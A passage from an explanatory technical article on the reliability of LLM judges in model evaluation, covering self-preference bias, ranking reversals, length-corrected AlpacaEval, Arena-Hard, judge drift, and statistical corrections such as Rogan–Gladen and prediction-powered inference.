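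The leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and it was worse on subjective questions. The judges also had difficulty recognizing their student models' answers, so a shared style may be enough to cause leakage even when the judge doesn't recognize the answer. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so benchmark builders may not know whether a judge from another company was used to train one of the models it is grading.

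### Remedies

Removing model names from the judge's prompt is easy, and the label-swapping experiment shows that names can matter. Hiding authorship completely is harder, because wording and layout can also give it away. Roytburg and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Mahbub and Feng tried to disrupt these clues by replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing whole answers. When Roytburg's team applied its own control to this setup, two of the three judges showed no self-preference even before the rewording. If those two judges voted for themselves less often afterwards, it would therefore be hard to conclude that rewording had removed a bias.

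Rewording answers makes sense if the judge is responding to familiar phrasing. In the rubric study, nine open-weight judges favoured their own code when they identified it as theirs (a ratio of 1.9), but not when they failed to (0.7). However, a paraphrase that preserves the meaning of a wrong answer also preserves any mistake the judge shares, and one that changes the meaning may damage a good answer. If a language model does the rewording, it may also replace the original model's style with its own.

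A judge from an unrelated family deals with shared mistakes better, as long as it is also good at the task. Leakage is one limit. Another is that no judge is unrelated to every model on a leaderboard that covers all major developers. The leaderboard's builders could exclude each judge from grading its own family, but then different judges would grade different models, and some judges are stricter than others.

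Using a panel of judges from several model families can reduce this bias. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families on the coding tests, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the IFEval prompts, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The panel's accuracy mattered more than the number of families in it. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so the ratio of 4.2 suggests that other judges missed some of the same mistakes.

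Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced the votes for wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. With the control for authorship, the excess fell for some judges but rose for others. For Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics, it rose from −3 to +18 points, although the two figures come from different numbers of questions. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval didn't reduce self-preference.

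Yang and colleagues had more success with a prompt that made the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then pick the overall winner by majority. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three improved much less on average.

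## How judge errors change a ranking of models

A judge that favours answers from its own model family grades some models more accurately than others. This can change the ranking, depending on the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and on how much the models differ in performance.

Take a benchmark on which the judge marks each answer correct or incorrect. If a model is truly right on a share $p$ of the questions, the judge will on average mark this share correct:

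$$\text{judged score} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The first term covers right answers the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers it accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, written in terms of failures, to estimate how often a model really fails.

### When errors cancel

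If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, the gap between two models' scores is

$$\text{judged gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 multiplies the true gap between two models by 0.6, so 5 points become 3. If model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, the judge marks 72% and 69% of their answers correct. Both scores are too high, but A is still ahead. The order stays the same as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which is true of any judge that does better than guessing. However, detecting a 3-point gap takes nearly three times as many questions as detecting a 5-point one.

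This guarantee covers only correct-or-incorrect verdicts. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that with three or more score levels, a judge that treats every model alike can still leave the true order undetermined. Suppose a right answer earns 2 marks, a partly right one 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge gives full marks to 80% of the partly right answers. Model X gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, so it should score 100. Model Y gets 80 partly right and 20 wrong, so it should score 80. The judge gives X 100 marks and Y 144. It applies the same rule to both models, but the rule raises only Y's score because X has no partly right answers.

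### When errors reverse the order

Now suppose the first judge gets better at spotting A's mistakes, so its specificity on A's answers rises to 0.9. Its specificity on B's answers is still 0.7, and its sensitivity is still 0.9 for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 |
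| Judged score | 66% | 69% |

The share of correct verdicts has risen from 83.5% to 86.5%, yet the judge now puts the weaker model ahead by 3 points. A researcher who tested the judge on both models' answers together would find a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.79, and could not tell from either figure that the ranking was wrong.

Adding more questions doesn't correct the ranking. With 10,000 questions per model, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.3 points, so B's false lead would be statistically significant. The closer the models are in true accuracy, the smaller the difference in the judge's error rates needed to reverse their order. In this example, B overtakes A once the judge's specificity on B's answers falls below about 0.79. If B were truly right 69% of the time, a specificity of 0.87 would be low enough to put it ahead.

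Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured uneven judge errors using real votes. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each with a vote for one of the two answers, and had five judges compare the same answers in both orders. They then ranked the models from the votes and, separately, from each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
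|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas understate how often the judges agreed with voters, because the sample has no human ties and every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. Haiku's kappa of 0.27 implies that it agreed with the voter about 69% of the time when it picked a winner. Haiku is still a mediocre grader, but its ranking of the models was close to the voters' because most of its disagreements averaged out.

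Luna's errors favored Anthropic's models. It gave them a win rate against other companies' models about 25 points higher than voters did, and it gave every other company's models a lower one. Voters had ranked the three Anthropic models last. As judges, Opus and Sonnet had a milder form of the same problem, ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth where voters ranked it seventh. The voters, rather than the judges, may have been wrong about Claude Opus 4, since the study measures preference and not correctness. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

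The study also tested whether extra verdicts would help, on 23 pairs of models where voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite on 22 of them. Doing the same with human votes took a sample of at least 50 on eight pairs, so Haiku and Flash-Lite were less noisy than individual voters. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts per pair.

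### Good graders and good rankers

Gera and colleagues tested whether judges that grade single answers well also rank models well. They compared the rankings from 48 judges with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The judges were ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it put about one pair of models in twelve in the wrong order. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well. Judges that were more accurate on RewardBench's pairs of answers did not always rank models better.

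Decisiveness, the tendency to exaggerate differences between models, was one of two traits that helped explain which judges ranked models well. Its correlation with ranking quality was 0.55. When people preferred a model's answers about 80% of the time, for example, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer them more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration distorts the scores without changing the order of the models, and the larger gaps are easier to detect with few prompts.

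The other trait was bias towards or against particular models, and judges with more of it produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56). Many judges had the same biases. Most overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They also tended to underrate GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. A panel of these judges would probably have made both mistakes too. The human votes came from a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the difference between the rankings.

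Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, used one set of answers and human labels to order 12 judges twice, by their accuracy on single pairs and by how well they ranked the models. The two orders differed substantially. The method of combining scores also affected the ranking of models. When Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time, ranking models by average score gave a correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena. Using the same scores to count which model scored higher on each prompt raised the correlation to 0.88. Weaker judges give most answers nearly the same score, and averaging over all prompts hides the small differences that remain.

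All of these studies used general chat prompts. On marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges' rankings typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval, from Stanford, was one of the two best-known rankings that use an AI judge. For each of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, with the two answers in random order. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer, and the leaderboard sorts models by win rate.

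The judge's bias toward long answers had a large effect on win rates. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on instruction $x$:

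$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + \psi \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta L$ is how much longer the model's answer is, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how much length helps this model. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence has less effect than the first. The last term adjusts for instructions that are easy or hard for the baseline.

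To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average the predictions again. Suppose the length term on one instruction is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to −0.4. The model's chance of winning is logistic(0.2), or 55%, with its extra length and logistic(−0.4), or 40%, without it. They estimate each instruction's difficulty once, from all the models together, and fit the rest separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. A small penalty keeps $\phi$ from growing too large. Without it, the regression could attribute a bad answer's loss to its shortness.

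The correction raised GPT-4-0613's score from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. A version of Mistral 7B from the company Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The regression removes whatever goes along with length, including both padding and information that a reader would want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore splits the win rate into a part unrelated to length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. The correction is also incomplete, since asking GPT-4-0613 for detailed answers instead of concise ones still raised its corrected score from 21.6% to 33.8%.

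### Arena-Hard and the top of the table

The team behind Chatbot Arena also built Arena-Hard, the other well-known ranking. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the team used language models to pick 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 written by Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, in both orders, and chooses one of five labels from "much better" to "much worse", which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. The team then fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which a big win counts for more than a narrow one, and converts each model's strength into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

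LMSYS reported a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between Arena-Hard's and Chatbot Arena's rankings of 20 models, and a later paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks*, reported 98.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's prompts explain much of this agreement. When GPT-4o simply picked the better answer, the correlation was 0.94 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.88 on AlpacaEval's. Having the judge choose among five labels generally worked less well than having it pick a winner.

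Correlations this high sound close to perfect, but they say little about the best models. Spearman's correlation depends on $d$, the difference between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models and places the bottom 30 correctly but reverses the order of the top eight. The squared differences in rank add up to 168, and the Spearman correlation $\rho$ is still 0.98. Someone who picked the top-ranked model would get the worst of those eight. AlpacaEval's ranking doesn't contain this error, but its correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out an error as large.

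The result also depends on which models are in the test. LMSYS calculated a correlation of 0.91 for the length-corrected AlpacaEval, using its own 20 models and only English votes. The correlation for MT-Bench was the same, but MT-Bench could confidently separate only 23% of the pairs of models. LMSYS therefore proposed a stricter measure that uses only the pairs Chatbot Arena can separate with confidence. For each pair, a benchmark scores +1 if it confidently ranks the models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, −1 if it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them with confidence. Arena-Hard averaged 89% on this measure and MT-Bench 26%.

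Gao and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau only for pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that voters couldn't separate. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, it dropped by 25 points for models about 40 rating points apart. That gap is typical of two versions of the same model, and it means people prefer the better one about 56% of the time.

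The scores on both leaderboards are now dated, since they mostly compare models from 2023 and 2024. One successor is AutoEval, which Arena (2026) launched on 30 July. It uses a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes. When a developer releases a model, AutoEval has the model answer real users' prompts, scores its answers against those of other models, and produces an estimated rating in under an hour. Human votes then replace the estimate as they come in.

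Arena tested AutoEval by training it on data up to April 2026 and having it rate more than 40 models. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later human ranking. AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap exceeded 15 points. A 15-point lead on an Elo-style scale means winning only about 52% of comparisons, so AutoEval did far better than the judges of 2024. Below 5 points, human votes couldn't separate the models either. But AutoEval predicts votes, including voters' errors, and two weeks before launching it, Arena added a separate leaderboard that adjusts for factual accuracy.

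*Decentralized Arena* (2026) has 66 models judge each other. It reports a correlation with human judgments of up to 97%, but the top models could still be ranked in the wrong order.

### What happens when developers optimise for the judge

Anyone who submits to a public benchmark can find out what kinds of answers its judge scores highly. The simplest way to exploit this is to generate many answers and submit the one that a similar judge scores highest. Suppose answers vary in quality, and the judge's errors vary just as much and are unrelated to quality. If a developer submits the best-scoring of 16 answers, half of the improvement in score will be real and half will be the judge's error. A rival who submits the first answer gets no such boost, so the same judge's errors now favor one developer over the other.

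The Snorkel model that lost eight places used this method, with a smaller preference model choosing among 16 answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the largest falls after the length correction were among open models trained on preference feedback. They regard this as consistent with developers having exploited AlpacaEval's bias, but it isn't proof, because preference training often makes answers longer even when nobody is targeting a particular benchmark.

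AlpacaEval's designers knew about the length bias and left it in because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. This was reasonable for a tool that helped them develop their own model. Once the tool became a leaderboard, developers had a reason to produce answers far longer than the ones on which people and the judge had agreed. So a judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may not agree with them on answers written to score well.

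Training on similar prompts also raises scores. AI Directory, a guide to AI tools, describes an experiment in which adding more Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on an Arena-related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at what Arena's users ask for, but a model trained without the data would look worse even if it were just as useful elsewhere. Even outputs with no useful content have scored highly on model-graded benchmarks.

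Correcting one bias still leaves others that can be exploited. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression can include other features, such as lists, but someone has to notice each feature first.

### Why a judge goes out of date

The answers a judge grades keep changing, even if nobody tries to exploit it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They collected answers to competition mathematics problems from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three base models as judges on answers from one group or the other, using three training methods. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

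All nine judges trained on answers from the weaker group of models were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger group's answers were more accurate on those than on the weaker group's. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from a mismatch between the answers a judge learned from and the ones it grades, rather than from stronger models making subtler mistakes. Retraining on the stronger group's answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

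These were small judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and a large general-purpose model may not lose accuracy over time in the same way. But Arena gives similar reasons for continually updating its reward model, saying that differences between models get subtler and users' idea of a good answer changes. If a judge is less accurate on answers from the newest models, its errors will also be uneven across a leaderboard that mixes old and new models, which can reverse a ranking.

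Replacing the judge solves this problem, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. When LMSYS switched Arena-Hard's judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus, the score of Yi-34B, an open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6 without any change to its answers, while GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6. GPT-4-0613's lead of almost 15 points over Yi became a 16-point deficit. A reader who compared Yi's new score with GPT-4-0613's old one would also conclude that Yi was better.

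The remedy is to regrade the old answers with the new judge. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this is usually safe, since judges trained on the stronger group's answers scored at most 3.3 points lower on the weaker group's answers than the judges they replaced, and sometimes scored higher. Regrading 50 models on Arena-Hard would cost only $1,250 at the $25 per model that LMSYS quoted in 2024. But the benchmark's builders must have kept the old answers, because nobody can generate them again once a company retires the model. Companies retire judges too, so builders who want to compare the old and new judges on the same answers have to do it while both are available.

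## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

The equation that gives a model's judged score from its true score can also be solved for the true score. This requires knowing roughly how often the judge errs, which can be estimated by having people label some of the answers it has graded. The labels are the expensive part, so much of the research is about how many of them a judge can save.

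### Undoing the judge's error rates

Solving that equation for $p$, the share of questions the model truly gets right, gives

$$p = \frac{\text{judged score} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a model's answers. The true rate of correct answers is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Of every 100 answers, 50 are right and 50 are wrong. The judge passes 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

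Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the accuracy of the model being graded. The judge above overestimates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and underestimates it for any model above that, so a model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

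The corrected score is uncertain because the judged score and both error rates are estimates. If $r$ is the judged score on $N$ answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ correct answers and $q_0$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ incorrect ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. The denominator is the main reason the margin is wide. For the judge above, dividing by 0.6 makes every sampling error 1.7 times as large. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the multiplier is 5.

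Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. They simulated this judge with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, and their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the few true rates where the bias disappears.

They also suggest choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label. If the true rate were 90%, labelling 150 correct and 50 incorrect answers instead of 100 of each would reduce the margin from about 9.3 points to 8.0. But this works only with answers already known to be right or wrong. Otherwise, finding 50 wrong answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time means labelling about 500.

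### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled items and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. With $v$ for the judge's verdict and $h$ for the human label (each 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), $N$ items graded by the judge alone and $n$ graded by both, the estimate is

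$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (v_j - h_j)$$

If the labelled items are a random sample, the judge's average verdict is the same in both sums apart from chance, so it cancels and leaves the average human label. This holds however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise, because the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(v)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(v-h)}{n}$$

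and the second term grows as the judge and the human labels diverge.

It can grow so much that throwing the judge away would be better. A tuned version, known as PPI++, prevents this. Writing $\bar{h}$ for the average human label and $\bar{v}$ for the judge's average verdict, it estimates

$$\hat{p}_{\text{tuned}} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{v}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{v}_{\text{labelled}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,v)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(v)}$$

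Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

Suppose people mark 52% of the labelled answers correct, while the judge passes 63% of those answers and 60% of the rest. The labelled answers seem to be slightly better than the rest by chance. Plain PPI subtracts the full 3-point difference from the human score of 52% and estimates 49%. If the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the human labels, part of that difference is probably noise, so the tuned version, with a weight of 0.57, subtracts 1.7 points and estimates 50.3%.

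PPI also works without changes on a scale from 1 to 10, since it only subtracts an average. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs a table of how often the judge gives each score for each true score, which has 36 entries on a six-point scale. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with 1,000 items and a judge that avoided extreme scores. The judge put 312 items in a category that should have had 250. The correction used 200 labelled items and reduced the count to 265.

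### One example through every method

Take the same judge, with 2,000 items that it graded alone and another 200 that people also labelled, 100 of them right and 100 wrong. These are the results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | ±9.6 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.4 |
| Tuned PPI | 50% | ±5.6 |

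The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong. Its variance, 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000, measures how precisely 2,000 verdicts estimate the judge's average verdict. More verdicts would shrink the margin around 60% without moving the estimate towards 50%.

For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the three terms in the numerator are 0.00012, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0024. This is worse than using the human labels alone, because the correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure the model directly. Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would reduce the margin of error only to 8.9 points.

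For PPI, the judge's error is +1 on 15% of items, −1 on 5% and 0 on the rest. The error's variance is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the human labels, so replacing the labels' variance with the error's gains very little. The tuned version of PPI, with a weight of 0.57, does better, making the 200 labels as informative as 303 would be without a judge.

The even split between right and wrong answers was deliberate only for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The other methods that use human labels need a random sample, which would be about even here because the true rate is 50%. Deliberately picking 100 right and 100 wrong answers would make the human labels average 50% for any model.

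So this judge, which is right on 80% of answers, adds the equivalent of about 100 labels to the 200. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would add about 560 and bring the margin down to 3.6 points. The benefit falls quickly as judges get worse because it depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels:

$$\text{effective labels} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}}$$

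The mediocre judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.375, and the better one 0.81.

The table's ranking of the methods holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples with randomly chosen labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is always less precise than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, no standard method beats tuned PPI. For finer scores, they got narrower intervals by fitting a curve that predicts the human score from the judge's score.

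Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as labelled and hid the rest. The judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with tuned PPI. By a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would have given an interval of about 25 points, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

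Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with seven judges on older Arena data. They calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85, and at 0.9 the correction helps only for models that are right between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges met this standard on Arena votes, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

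### Why a judge saves at most half the labels on a stronger model

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method using only right-or-wrong verdicts and a random sample of human labels can be more precise than optimally tuned PPI. Even with unlimited verdicts, such a method can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by at most a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

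A theorem limits how much a judge can help when it agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. In that case $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, can't exceed one half, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

An example shows why. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten mistakes in grading them, the verdicts are most useful when the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Even then, a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and a label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead makes its ten mistakes by accepting every answer, a label is worth only 1. In the first case, the value of a label approaches the limit of 2 as the model and judge both near perfection.

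The theorem matters most for new models, because the judge is often an older, weaker model. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. The limit is generally twice the ratio of the model's mistakes to the judge's, so it rises to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. A judge with a reliable reference answer might be right on 96% of both correct and incorrect answers. If the model is right half the time, each human label would then be worth 6.5 labels used without the judge.

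The limit is an upper bound, and the actual factor can be much lower. In the example, the mediocre judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the model on 50%, so the theorem's limit is a factor of 5. The actual factor is 1.6, even with unlimited verdicts.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models from 2024. On MMLU, the judge counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The factor was often far below 2, and it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. The theorem assumes the judge is no better than the model it grades, but the factor was usually below 2 even when the judge was somewhat better.

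Two refinements helped a little. The first was to have Llama 3.1 405B supply the probability it gave to each answer instead of a plain verdict. This raised the factor for every model, to slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B. The second was to analyze MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two better models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

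Other work the paper cites fits this pattern. In 2018, a method equivalent to tuned PPI saved only about 10% of human labels when it used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. Later studies with language models rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than half. The models in these experiments are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are current.

### Significant differences that don't exist

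Many researchers skip the correction. They check the judge against a small set of human labels, report good agreement, then run a standard significance test on the judge's raw scores. If two models are equally good, a test at the usual 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows in simulations that tests on raw scores from biased judges find one far more often, even when the judge agrees well with human labels.

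For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9 on both weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation. Agreement in that range is conventionally called "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores increased.

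This is probably because agreement falls mainly when the judge's scores are noisy, while false positives come from a bias that favours one model, and noise can hide that bias.

Suppose two models each write 500 answers that are equally good on average, and the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge adds 0.15 points to the first model's answers because they are longer. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, its scores have a correlation of only about 0.45 with quality, and a statistical test finds a false difference between the models about 19% of the time. If that error falls to 0.3 points, the correlation rises to about 0.96, but the test finds a false difference 62% of the time because there is less random error to hide the judge's bias. The 0.15-point shift hardly affects the correlation, so a researcher who saw only the 0.96 correlation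 would not know about the bias.

Cohen's kappa on right-or-wrong verdicts is an exception, because the false-positive risk falls as kappa rises. This is probably because such a verdict can't be slightly too high, so any bias has to appear as outright disagreement, which lowers kappa. But in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, the false-positive rate was still about 37%.

Arawjo also shows the problem in real data, using 860 essays by students learning English on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays, and their averaged scores agreed with the raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66 on a labelled sample. A test on those averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mostly because the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those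 on another by 0.06. With PPI and 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected analysis gave a false positive 3.7% of the time.

Judge bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated comparison of two writing styles, the judge's scores were biased toward long answers and the better style produced shorter ones, so the two styles tied on raw scores. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per style gave the better style a lead of 1.4 points out of 25, close to its true lead of 1.5.

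Arawjo concludes that judge scores must be corrected no matter how often the judge agrees with humans. That seems right for close comparisons, but when the gap between two models is very large, their ranking can hold without correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the human labels on a share $r$ of answers can misstate a model's score by at most $1-r$. If the errors for two models run in opposite directions, the gap between them can be off by up to $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement on each model, that is 30 percentage points, so bias alone can't account for a larger lead, but it could account for almost any lead between two recent models from leading companies.

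### How many labels it takes

Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, because PPI can do worse than human labels alone with so few. He recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. He considers a judge worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge. For right-or-wrong verdicts, 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, so the judge in the example, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.375 and a kappa of 0.60, is close to the threshold. "Substantial" agreement, which begins at a kappa of 0.61, is roughly where a judge starts to be useful after correction, although researchers often cite it as a reason not to correct.

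These minimums are for making the statistics work and don't guarantee a useful answer. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the effective number of labels is 47, which still leaves a margin of error of 14 percentage points for a model that is right half the time.

The next table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a given margin of error on one model's score. The figures are for the judge from the example and assume a true rate of 50% and unlimited judge verdicts.

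| Method | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, labels split evenly | 640 | 1,780 | 4,000 |
| Human labels alone | 380 | 1,070 | 2,400 |
| PPI | 290 | 810 | 1,820 |
| Tuned PPI | 240 | 670 | 1,500 |
| Tuned PPI at Dorner and colleagues' limit ($\rho^2$ = 0.5) | 190 | 530 | 1,200 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many human labels with every method, and running the judge on more items can't change that. In the example, going from 2,000 judge verdicts to an unlimited number would reduce the tuned margin only from 5.6 points to 5.5.

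Comparing two models takes more labels because both scores are uncertain. If each score has a margin of error of 5.6 points and the estimates are independent, the margin on the gap is 8 points. Reducing that to 5 would take about 480 labels per model with the tuned method, and a true gap of exactly 5 points would still be statistically significant only about half the time. It usually helps to have both models answer the same questions and have people label both answers to each, because the difficulty of the questions then affects both scores.

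### Labels from another model's answers

Labeling one model's answers and reusing the results for the next would avoid collecting hundreds of labels for every model, but this reuse affects the two corrections differently.

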